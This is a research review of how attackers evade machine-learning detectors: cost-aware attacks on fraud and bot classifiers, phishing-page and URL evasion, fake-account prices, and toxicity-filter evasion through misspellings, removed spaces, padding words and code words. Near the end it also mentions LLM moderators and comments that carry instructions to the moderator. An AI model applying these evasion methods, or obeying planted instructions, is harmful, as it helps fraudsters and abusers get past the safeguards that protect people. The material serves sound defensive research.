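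Research on evasion mostly limits the attacker by how far the altered input lies from the original. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) argue that this is the wrong limit for tabular data. Nobody can say whether replacing an Android phone with an iPhone is a small change to a payment record, but the change does cost the fraudster something.

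### Attacks that have to make a profit

Kireev and colleagues define the attacker's profit as

$$u = g(x^*) - \sum_i c_i(x_i, x_i^*)$$

where $g$ is what the attacker earns if the altered input $x^*$ gets through, and $c_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$ from $x_i$ to $x_i^*$. They consider one attacker with a fixed budget and another who will spend any amount that still leaves a chosen profit.

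One study used about 600,000 transactions from a 2019 competition. It assumed that a fraudster could change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the type of payment card for $20, a typical price for a card on darknet markets. A distance that only counts changed features would treat a new device and a new card as equal, although the card costs 200 times as much. The fraudster gains the amount of the transaction, so buying a card to get a $15 payment accepted loses $5, while buying one for a $200 payment leaves $180.

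The simulated attacker can see the classifier's score and repeatedly makes the change that moves it most per dollar. This is the same ratio used to find the cheapest feature in the earlier threshold example. Against a neural network for tables, this attack succeeded more often and at lower cost than a standard distance-based method adapted from image research. The table shows the share of correct decisions that the attack reversed, averaged over three kinds of classifier. The second dataset contains Twitter accounts, which the classifier sorts into people and bots.

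| Limit on spending | Card payments | Twitter accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Low budget ($10 for payments, $1,000 for accounts) | 45.3% | 80.2% |
| High budget ($30 for payments, $10,000 for accounts) | 56.6% | 85.4% |
| No more than the attack earns | 56.2% | 21.6% |

An attacker with $10 can't buy a card, so the most they could spend on a payment was 30 cents. That was enough for four fifths of the successes that were possible with $30, which pays for all three changes. (The paper also gives 68.2% for unlimited spending. This is hard to explain, since the three changes together cost only $20.30, and broader searches with no spending limit reached about 56%.)

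For the Twitter accounts, assuming a fixed budget of $1,000 makes the classifier look almost four times as vulnerable as it is to an attacker who wants to break even. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Kireev and colleagues used an account's number of followers as the attacker's gain. This in effect values each follower at a dollar, while the websites that Yang and colleagues surveyed sold followers for less than five cents each.

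The payment results depend on assumptions too. The researchers estimated the prices themselves, and they counted the whole transaction as gain, which ignores what a thief loses when reselling stolen goods. They also assumed that the attacker can check the classifier's score without limit. A bank that only approves or refuses payments would slow the attacker down, and the refusals might get the card blocked. However, a cautious low estimate of the prices is enough for the defender, because a classifier that withstands an attacker with low costs will also withstand one with higher costs.

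### Protecting the payments worth stealing

The simplest defence is to delete every feature that the attacker could change. Kireev and colleagues measured what this does to accuracy:

| Data | All features | Changeable features deleted | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

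The Twitter classifiers relied on the changeable features enough for most attacks to succeed, even though those features added little to their performance. Deleting the features is clearly worthwhile there, but it protects only against the changes that the researchers priced, which did not include buying followers. For payments and loans, deleting the changeable features makes the classifier much less useful.

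The loan data show why. Kireev and colleagues treated 28 of the 33 features as changeable, at prices from $0.10 for the hour of the application to $1,000 for a fake diploma. For credit scores they modelled "piggybacking", in which someone with a good record shares their credit for a fee. Each round costs $10,000 and halves the distance between the applicant's score and the maximum of 1, so moving from $x$ to $x'$ takes

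$$n = \log_2\frac{1-x}{1-x'}$$

rounds. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs as much as going from 0.9 to 0.95. But the researchers counted the whole loan as gain, and the average profit came to between $400,000 and $600,000, so even these prices would deter few attackers.

A less drastic defence is adversarial training, which normally assumes the same attack budget for every example. Kireev and colleagues instead set each example's budget to what the attacker would gain from it minus the profit the attacker wants. If the attacker wants at least $50, training protects a $500 payment against changes that cost up to $450 and leaves a $40 payment unprotected. For the same accuracy, this gave more protection against attackers who seek a profit, but neither kind of training was consistently better against attackers with a fixed budget.

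Fixed-budget training hardly helped the loan classifier against attackers who seek a profit, and one setting even increased their average profit. When attackers could change the transaction amount, stricter training with the new method no longer reliably gave more protection, probably because the training treated the gain as fixed.

### Do importance rankings guide evasion?

Gressel, Hegde and colleagues (2021) used feature rankings to attack phishing detectors in *Feature Importance Guided Attack*. They collected 348,739 web pages, about 40% of them phishing, and computed 52 features from each page's address and code. The attack shifts the highest-ranked features towards their average values on legitimate pages. The attacker needs data like the detector's training data but no knowledge of the detector itself, so the rankings reflect the attacker's own analysis of the data and don't directly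 measure what the detector relies on.

Gressel and colleagues tried five ranking methods. All five worked equally well for logistic regression and two neural networks. For three detectors based on decision trees, which classify inputs by a series of thresholds, two rankings did better than the others and one did poorly. They conclude that the number of features changed and the size of the change matter far more than the ranking.

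The study is weak evidence that importance rankings help attackers. It compared the rankings with each other but not with a random order, so it can't show how much any of them contributed. The best attacks on the tree-based detectors also changed 20 to 25 of the 52 features, so different rankings would have selected many of the same ones. The best attack on one neural network changed 49, so the choice of ranking could hardly affect which features were changed.

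The study is more informative about how changing a real page differs from changing a number in a table. Gressel and colleagues made real pages by only adding invisible elements to the code, so that each page still worked and looked the same. They did not change the web address. These restrictions limited the attack to eight features, including at most three of the ten that one ranking had placed highest. Adding one kind of element also changed other features. The size of change in this table is relative to the sum of a page's feature values after rescaling, so 4.0 means four times that sum.

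| Detector | Success when changing numbers | Size of change | Success with real pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 100% | 0.25 | 1.4% |
| Neural network (FastAI) | 100% | 0.49 | 21.1% |
| Neural network (perceptron) | 100% | 0.57 | 12.7% |
| Random forest | 96.2% | 4.0 | 10.7% |
| XGBoost | 99.5% | 4.0 | 8.5% |
| Decision tree | 98.7% | 4.0 | 24.0% |

Logistic regression looked like the easiest detector to evade when the researchers changed numbers, but it was the hardest to evade with real pages. The single decision tree went from one of the hardest to the easiest. A developer who relied on the first test could easily have picked a bad detector. The rankings may have reversed because logistic regression gave more weight to features that the researchers couldn't change on a real page, though they didn't test this.

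The average success rate with real pages was 13%. (The paper's introduction gives 52%, but its abstract and results table support the lower figure.) Still, the attack raised the share of phishing pages that XGBoost missed sevenfold, from 1.4% to 9.8%. Gressel and colleagues point out that this would attract people who build phishing sites in bulk, and they expect a more carefully engineered attack to do much better.

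### Phishing with more effort or a copy of the detector

*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) also found that realistic attacks had modest effects on phishing detectors. It compared attackers who can interfere at different stages between the web page and the detector's decision. The realistic attacks required few resources and degraded detectors by 3% to 10%. The paper describes some detectors as immune to the most realistic attacks because the loss was not statistically significant ($p = 0.22$), but the test may have missed a small loss.

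A skilled person can do much better than an automated method with strict limits. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes a contest in which the organisers provided ten phishing sites and seven detectors. Contestants had to alter each site's code so that the site looked exactly the same but every detector gave it less than a 10% probability of being phishing. In their own trial, the organisers evaded all seven detectors with all ten sites after a few days of intense effort. That would be a lot of work for a single site, but very little per victim if a criminal group reused the altered site as a template thousands of times.

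Some phishing detectors classify a site by its web address, which an attacker has to pay to register. In *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2020) generated variants of addresses that evaded such detectors. Producing a variant that was available for registration took 23 milliseconds, and the median price was $11.99 a year. Almost all of the attacker's expense is therefore the registration fee. If 10,000 people visit the site before someone blocks it, the address costs about a tenth of a cent per visitor. Blocking addresses sooner raises the cost per visitor, even if the detector doesn't improve.

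The search is also easier if the attacker can get a copy of the detector. Google's Chrome browser includes a phishing filter that runs on the user's computer, so an attacker can study it without sending suspicious queries to anyone. *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2016) used this filter as a case study because earlier research had concentrated on experimental classifiers and neglected those installed on users' machines.

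Google later added a neural network that examines an image of the page. Miao, Feng and colleagues (2023) report in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that they could bypass it completely with pages that still looked convincing. Switching from page code to images changed which features the attacker had to fake, but the attacker still had a copy of the classifier. The paper proposes two ways to defend it.

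### Features of an account's connections

Scammers on a social network need accounts. In *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021), researchers at Facebook describe a detector, DEC, that ignores most of what an account's owner controls. An owner can decide how many friend requests to send, but not how many their friends send. DEC uses more than 20,000 features that the owner doesn't directly control, such as the average age of their friends' accounts, or properties of other accounts registered from the same internet address. It usually looks two steps away from the account and samples up to 50 neighbours for each feature. Yang and colleagues had earlier used a few such features on Twitter.

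Xu and colleagues left out an account's own features for two reasons. In an experimental spam model, whether a user had posted a link became the dominant feature, because spammers post links much more often than other people do. The model then flagged almost everyone who posted a link, including ordinary users. The feature was also easy to fake, since a spammer could put the address in a picture instead.

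The earlier cost formula shows how much protection connections can give. Suppose changing one account's feature by $d$ units costs $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$, and DEC uses the average of that feature over $n$ neighbours, of which the attacker controls a share $s$. To move the average by $d$, each controlled neighbour has to move by $d/s$, so the total cost is

$$ns \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}c\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)^2 = \frac{n}{s}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$$

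If an account has 50 neighbours and the attacker controls a tenth of them, the cost of this is 500 times that of changing the account's own feature. But the protection disappears if the attacker builds a ring of fake accounts connected only to each other. If the attacker moves the feature of every account in the ring by $d$, every average also moves by $d$, and the cost per account is the same as for a direct feature. Xu and colleagues answer that an isolated ring is itself suspicious, and that a ring with enough links to real users brings those users' data into the two-step features.

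In a test on 60,000 accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks, DEC caught half of the abusive accounts with its threshold set so that 95% of the accounts it flagged were really abusive. A traditional model of account behaviour couldn't reach that precision at any threshold. Some of this improvement comes from DEC's training rather than its features. DEC learns first from millions of rough, automatic labels and then from 240,000 human ones, and a version without the second stage caught only 22% of the abusive accounts.

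In a month of normal use, at least 97% of the accounts that DEC flagged were abusive. Reviewers also labelled 20,000 randomly chosen users a day, and Xu and colleagues estimate from these labels that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive. Without DEC the share would have been 5.2%, so DEC reduced it by 27%. This assumes that Facebook's other systems would not have caught the same accounts later, and it leaves out fakes that fooled the reviewers. The reduction also applies to only a small remainder of the problem, since Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most of them within minutes of registration, according to Xu and colleagues' slides.

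Facebook had seen attackers adapt to new detectors within hours, but it received no reports of this after launching DEC, and the detector's performance stayed stable over the month. Xu and colleagues think this is because the features are hard to manipulate. Attackers may also have failed to work out which features mattered, and that protection could weaken as they learn more. They can also avoid the difficulty of faking the features by stealing an account, which comes with real friends. DEC has a category for hijacked accounts, but the published results don't show how well it detects them.

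Xu and colleagues also explain why a small trial can make a detector look better than it is. If Facebook tests a new model on a few users, attackers lose little and have no reason to change their methods. They respond only after a wider launch, and the model's performance then falls.

### What a fake account costs

The prices of accounts for sale show how a registration check affects an attacker's costs. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts*, Thomas, McCoy and colleagues (2013) bought about 121,000 Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months in 2012 and 2013, with Twitter's permission. The median price was 4 cents. The table also includes advertised prices for Facebook accounts, but the researchers were not allowed to buy these, so some of the offers may have been scams.

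| Type of account | Price per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Twitter, email address not confirmed | $30 |
| Twitter, email address confirmed | $47 |
| Facebook, no phone check | $100 |
| Facebook, phone number checked | $450–1,500 |

Accounts with a confirmed email address cost over 50% more on average than those without, even though merchants could buy the addresses in bulk for around half a cent each. The averages come from different merchants, so some of the gap may have other causes. Thomas and colleagues say that phone checks made accounts up to 150 times as expensive, but that figure compares the most expensive Facebook accounts with the cheapest Twitter ones. Among Facebook accounts alone, phone checks raised the price by a factor of between 4.5 and 15.

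Twitter also showed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs, when too many registrations came from one internet address. Merchants failed 92% of these puzzles but kept trying. They also had thousands of internet addresses, so most of their accounts never triggered a puzzle.

Old accounts can be surprisingly cheap. One merchant sold Thomas and colleagues accounts that were typically 323 days old for 4 cents each, the same as the median price for all accounts. Merchants can produce such accounts by registering thousands and waiting. Yang and colleagues had rated account age among the hardest features to fake, citing an established account that cost $1,550, but that account was probably valuable for its followers or history. A detector that relies on age alone would give an attacker a large advantage for a few cents.

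The researchers built a classifier from patterns in account names and the registration process to find the merchants' other accounts. Merchants could easily have changed these patterns in new accounts, so the researchers applied the classifier only to past registrations, which the merchants could no longer change. Twitter then disabled 95% of the fraudulent accounts registered by these merchants. Immediately afterwards, 90% of newly bought accounts were suspended on arrival. Advertised prices hardly changed, but if only one account in ten works, a working account effectively costs 40 cents instead of 4, unless the merchant replaces the suspended ones. Krebs on Security (2013), a security news site, reported that one merchant had temporarily stopped selling Twitter accounts.

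### What banks and platforms don't publish

The account prices are more than a decade old, and both the registration checks and the tools for passing them have changed since. The prices are useful for comparing barriers, but not for estimating what an attacker pays today. Updating them would require buying accounts again, ideally with the platform's help in checking the purchases. Thomas and colleagues couldn't get permission from the other companies whose accounts were on sale.

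Even less is known about banks. Kireev and colleagues had real transactions, but they had to estimate the attacker's prices and train their own classifiers. Their results therefore don't show how much any bank relies on a customer's device type, or how many payments a bank will refuse before it blocks the card. The labels can also be wrong, because a fraud that nobody notices stays in the records as a genuine payment. A detector can look accurate on such records while missing the frauds that attackers have learned to disguise.

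Facebook published more than most companies, but its employees chose the measures and labelled the accounts, and the paper gives only a few examples of the 20,000 features. Facebook had good reason to withhold the full list, which would help attackers find the features they need to fake. But without it, outsiders can't tell whether attackers fail because the features are hard to fake or because they haven't discovered them yet.

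A bank could privately investigate whether its fraud detector relies on features that attackers can cheaply fake. It could measure the spurious scores of a new device type and email domain on confirmed frauds that the detector caught. Its investigators could estimate the cost of faking these features from what fraudsters pay for cards, phones and accounts. The bank could then publish the number of successes per dollar without naming the features.

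## Content moderation

Platforms use toxicity classifiers to hide abusive comments or send them to human moderators. People who post abuse have fewer expenses than fraudsters because they can write and reword comments for free, although readers must still be able to understand the insult. A classifier can miss abuse or flag harmless comments, so a test that measures only one of these errors can make a bad classifier look good.

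### How identity terms became signs of abuse

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". About 9.6% of the comments were toxic, and the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. This works out to nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" being toxic. The same calculation gives only about 11% for "black". The labels were mostly correct, as *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) points out, but the training data contained too few harmless uses of some words for the classifier to learn to tell them from toxic ones.

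To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues put 51 identity terms into templates, such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They computed the false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences flagged) for each term $t$ and added up the distances from the overall rate:

$$\sum_{t} \left|\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t\right|$$

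They did the same for the false negative rate, the share of toxic sentences the classifier misses. Both rates depend on the threshold for flagging a comment, so *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later proposed measures that compare the classifier's scores directly.

The remedy was to add 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms, matched by length because toxic comments tend to be short. This lowered the sum for false positives from 74.1 to 52.9, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly. A sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51 for one model, so these figures are probably totals for all ten training runs. If so, the average distance for a term fell from about 15 percentage points to 10.

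### When one error hides another

Abusers can lower their toxicity score by leaving out words that the classifier treats as toxic or adding words that it treats as harmless. They have no reason to add identity terms, which raise the score. A classifier that relies on these terms therefore mainly harms people who mention a group for ordinary reasons, often because they belong to it.

Relying on identity terms can also hide how poorly a classifier recognises hostility. Suppose the log odds that a comment is toxic are $-2 + 3a + 1.5b$, where $a$ is 1 if the comment names a group and $b$ is 1 if it contains a hostile phrase. The classifier flags any comment whose log odds are above zero.

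| Comment | Original weights | Weight on the name removed | Name removed, hostile phrase raised to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, names the group | +1 (flagged) | −2 (passes) | −2 (passes) |
| Hostile, names the group | +2.5 (flagged) | −0.5 (missed) | +1 (flagged) |
| Hostile, uses a code word for the group | −0.5 (missed) | −0.5 (missed) | +1 (flagged) |

A classifier that relies on a group's name to detect abuse will score very well if the developer tests it only on hostile comments that name the group. That test won't show that the classifier also flags harmless comments containing the name and misses hostile comments that use a code word instead. Removing the weight on the name stops the false alarms, but the classifier then also misses the hostile comments it had caught only because they named the group.

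Commercial services can also make far more errors of one kind than the other. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services with about five million queries in 2024. On comments from the CivilComments collection, Google's service missed 1.8% of the abuse but flagged 58.4% of the harmless comments. Jigsaw's service, Perspective, was tested on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written sentences in which any hatred is usually implicit. It missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones.

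### Misspellings, missing spaces and "love"

*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of Perspective in February 2017, shortly after its launch. The researchers took nine insulting sentences with toxicity scores of 79% to 91% from Perspective's demonstration website. When they misspelled the insulting words or added punctuation to them, the scores fell to between 2% and 20%. Negating the insults had much less effect. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, while a version that kept the insult but swapped two of its letters scored 17%.

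Finding these changes took little effort, since anyone could type a sentence into the website and see its score. A misspelling that worked in one sentence tended to work in others, so an abuser could reuse it.

In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested changes of this kind on a larger scale. They rebuilt seven hate-speech detectors from four earlier papers, using one dataset of personal attacks on Wikipedia and three of tweets. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of hate that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. When they trained four of the designs on the same data, the scores differed by at most 0.07, but no detector scored above 0.51 on a dataset other than the one it was trained on.

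The researchers then altered the hateful texts in six ways. They introduced typos, replaced letters with numbers, added extra spaces, removed spaces, added 10 to 50 common English words at the end, or added 10 to 50 words typical of harmless texts at the end. The table gives F1 scores for the hateful class for five of the detectors. The last column shows the scores when spaces were removed and the word "love" was added.

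| Detector | Unchanged | Typos | No spaces | Common words added | Common words, after retraining | No spaces plus "love" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Characters, neural network | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Words, LSTM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Words, CNN+GRU | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
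| Words, logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The word-based detectors replace every word outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" symbol. A message without spaces is treated as one long unknown word, so these detectors can't distinguish hateful messages from others. The character-based detectors use short strings of letters, most of which survive when the spaces are removed. Gröndahl and colleagues therefore recommend character-based designs. But they had trained both character-based detectors on Wikipedia comments and all the word-based ones on tweets, which are much shorter, so some of the difference may come from the data.

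Despite the paper's title, adding the word "love" had very little effect. Removing the spaces had already reduced the word-based detectors' scores to almost zero, and adding "love" lowered the character-based scores by only 0.01 or 0.02. The results for adding common words, known in spam filtering as the good word attack, are better evidence that harmless text can hide abuse. This attack worked against both word-based and character-based detectors. The word-based logistic regression was an exception because its main alternative to "hateful" was "offensive", and ordinary words don't make a text look offensive.

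Gröndahl and colleagues argue that hate speech detectors have a basic flaw: they weigh all the text in a message, when any hateful part should be enough to flag it. Retraining on examples padded with extra words restored most of the lost performance, as it did for Lowd and Meek's spam filters. Gröndahl and colleagues did not test whether an abuser could evade the retrained detectors with a new list of words.

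They also retested Perspective on Hosseini and colleagues' nine sentences. Eight of the nine misspelled versions now scored above 0.5, so most of the original weakness had disappeared in less than two years. Removing the spaces and adding "love" brought every sentence below 0.40, the limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic". But eight of the nine scores were between 0.35 and 0.37, whatever the sentence said. Hosseini and colleagues had noticed that Perspective gave 34% to most misspelled and random words. The new scores may therefore be close to a default for text the system didn't recognize, in which case "love" again had little effect.

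These results are now out of date. Modern language models split unfamiliar strings into smaller pieces instead of discarding them, so a missing space no longer erases a whole message. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) still found serious shortcomings in Perspective after a major update in 2022. Jigsaw has since deprecated the service, according to *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), and platforms are turning to language models.

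### Functional tests for hate speech

A developer can't see from overall accuracy which kinds of comment a classifier gets wrong. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed an idea from software engineering and wrote a separate test for each ability a classifier should have. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. The 29 tests contain 3,728 short sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, including threats, slurs and misspellings. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

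They tested two versions of BERT, each trained on different data, as well as Perspective and a commercial product called SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of sentences classified correctly in eight of the tests.

| Test | Correct answer | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
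| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hate with swapped letters | Hateful | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Hate with added spaces | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
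| Hate with numbers for letters | Hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

The first version of BERT caught 89% of explicit hatred, but it also flagged 79% of neutral mentions. Much of its success may therefore have come from reacting to the group's name. SiftNinja never flagged a neutral mention, but only because it flagged hardly anything. Perspective did fairly well on both tests but still flagged 96% of the sentences that negated hate. Hosseini and colleagues had found this weakness in 2017.

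HateCheck's misspelling tests use a known method of evasion, but it leaves out others. None of its 29 tests pads a hateful message with harmless text, and only one covers implicit insults. Its sentences average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation. A classifier could therefore pass every test and still be easy to evade.

### Coded language and live moderation

Abusers and other users change spellings and use code words to evade moderation. *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny* (2022) describes earlier research on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where political activists replaced censored keywords with words that sound the same. The censors' software matched keywords, so it missed the substitutes. Tests for this kind of evasion have to suit the language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, adapts its misspellings for Arabic and Mandarin.

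An abuser can easily replace an insult with a code word, but the code word works only if readers know it. If few people do, the insult reaches a small audience and its target may not understand it. Once many people know the code word, moderators can learn it too. An abuser who wants a wide audience therefore has to keep changing codes, much as a spammer has to change words each time a spam filter is retrained.

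Hartmann and colleagues read 1,086 hateful texts that the five commercial services had failed to flag and recorded the apparent reason for each error. Depending on the service, implicit hatred accounted for 19% to 28% of the errors, unusual names for the targeted group for 8% to 15%, and misspellings for at most 3%. Most of the texts came from datasets whose writers weren't trying to get past these services, so the low figure for misspellings doesn't show that misspelling is a poor method of evasion. A determined abuser could choose a rarer disguise that works better.

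The researchers also used SHAP to see which words contributed to the errors. Words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" often contributed to false alarms, while positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" contributed to missed hate. An editing test supported the finding on identity terms: replacing the name of a majority group with "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. In general, replacements changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, whose scores were already high.

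No such test followed for the positive words, so their spurious scores are unknown.

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, a tool that the live-streaming platform Twitch gives its streamers to hold back unwanted chat messages. They set up private streams and sent over 107,000 comments from four datasets. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments.

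Three smaller experiments showed how much AutoMod depended on particular words:

- **Adding slurs.** The researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the names of groups with slurs. It then caught all of them.
- **Harmless uses.** They generated educational or empowering sentences containing sensitive words. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of them at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest, although Twitch's guidelines allow such uses when the intent is clear.
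- **Respelling.** They altered 50 offensive terms in six ways. The share caught fell from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the alteration, but AutoMod recognised nearly every version of the most notorious slurs.

Someone who wants to offend won't choose words that AutoMod catches, so the first experiment is useful mainly for what it suggests about attackers who leave slurs out. About 90% of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed contained no profanity. Avoiding slurs is easy and may not weaken the insult much.

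Any Twitch streamer can test messages on a private channel, so a small search for weaknesses is easy. Sending messages in bulk was harder for the study's researchers, because Twitch repeatedly banned their chatbots and they had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. An abuser who wants a few phrases that get through would need far fewer tests.

### Moderators that read a written policy

A language model can moderate without training on labelled comments. The platform puts its rules and the comment into the prompt and asks whether the comment breaks them. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how this lets a platform change its rules by editing text. Shukla and colleagues gave several language models Twitch's guidelines and found that the models outperformed AutoMod. But they ran the slur and respelling experiments only on AutoMod, so the comparison doesn't show which words the language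 models relied on.

Chance and Chang tested eight systems on a hard case, slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Four were general language models, including GPT-4o, and four were built for moderation. Most of the eight date from around 2024, and current models are far more capable. The 300 test posts each contained one of three slurs, and at least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. About 59% of the uses were reclaimed and the rest were derogatory.

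None of the systems agreed reliably with the community. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. It also flagged nearly every derogatory use, so a test on abuse alone would have rated it almost perfect. (Its developers designed it to judge requests to chatbots, which these posts are not.)

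These results suggest that several systems react to the slur itself, but every post contained a slur and the researchers didn't test versions without it. They analysed the explanations that five of the models wrote. When the prompt included definitions, the models used the same vocabulary to justify both answers. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the longer prompt, became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of why a post was derogatory. A moderation model's explanation may therefore repeat the policy without revealing which part of the comment led to its answer. Removing the slur, or changing the words around it, would be a better test.

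Written policies may also give abusers new cues to fake. The community members judged each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group, which a platform usually can't check. If a policy exempts reclaimed slurs, an anonymous abuser can claim to be a member in a few words. If the platform publishes the policy, abusers can also find the exemptions with less searching. A comment can also contain instructions to the moderator, like the hidden instructions that Fomin's detectors were built to catch. None of these studies measured how often such tricks succeed.

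### Does reducing identity-term bias let more abuse through?

A change that lowers every toxicity score will reduce false alarms but also make a classifier miss more abuse. Chance and Chang saw a similar effect when they added a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Chance and Chang attribute this improvement to a uniform drop in scores, although the drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, and warn that ShieldGemma may now miss more real abuse. A platform that measured only false alarms would not have noticed the lower scores for derogatory uses.

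Retraining can also reduce one type of error while increasing the other, as it did with one of Ravuru and Srivastava's methods. Zorian (2019), in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification*, likewise reports that completely removing bias from a dataset can make results worse.

There is also good evidence that the two errors can fall at the same time. Adding harmless passages to Dixon and colleagues' training data raised the classifier's AUC on the template sentences from 0.952 to 0.960 and barely changed it on ordinary comments (0.960 before, 0.959 after). AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so lowering every score by the same amount could not have produced this improvement. The differences between identity terms in how much abuse the classifier missed also shrank. That alone would be weak evidence, because these differences would stay the same if the classifier missed more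 abuse about every group equally.

A classifier that recognises hostility well can rely less on the group's name, as in the last column of the log-odds example. Consistent with this, Perspective was better than either version of BERT in Röttger and colleagues' tests, both at allowing neutral mentions of a group and at catching explicit hatred.

But all these comparisons use comments that nobody had altered to get past the improved classifier. Dixon and colleagues' templates name the group in every sentence, so they can't show what happens when an abuser uses a code word instead. To find out, a developer could set the old and improved classifiers to flag the same share of harmless comments about each group, then respell, pad and substitute code words in abusive comments and compare how many get past each classifier.
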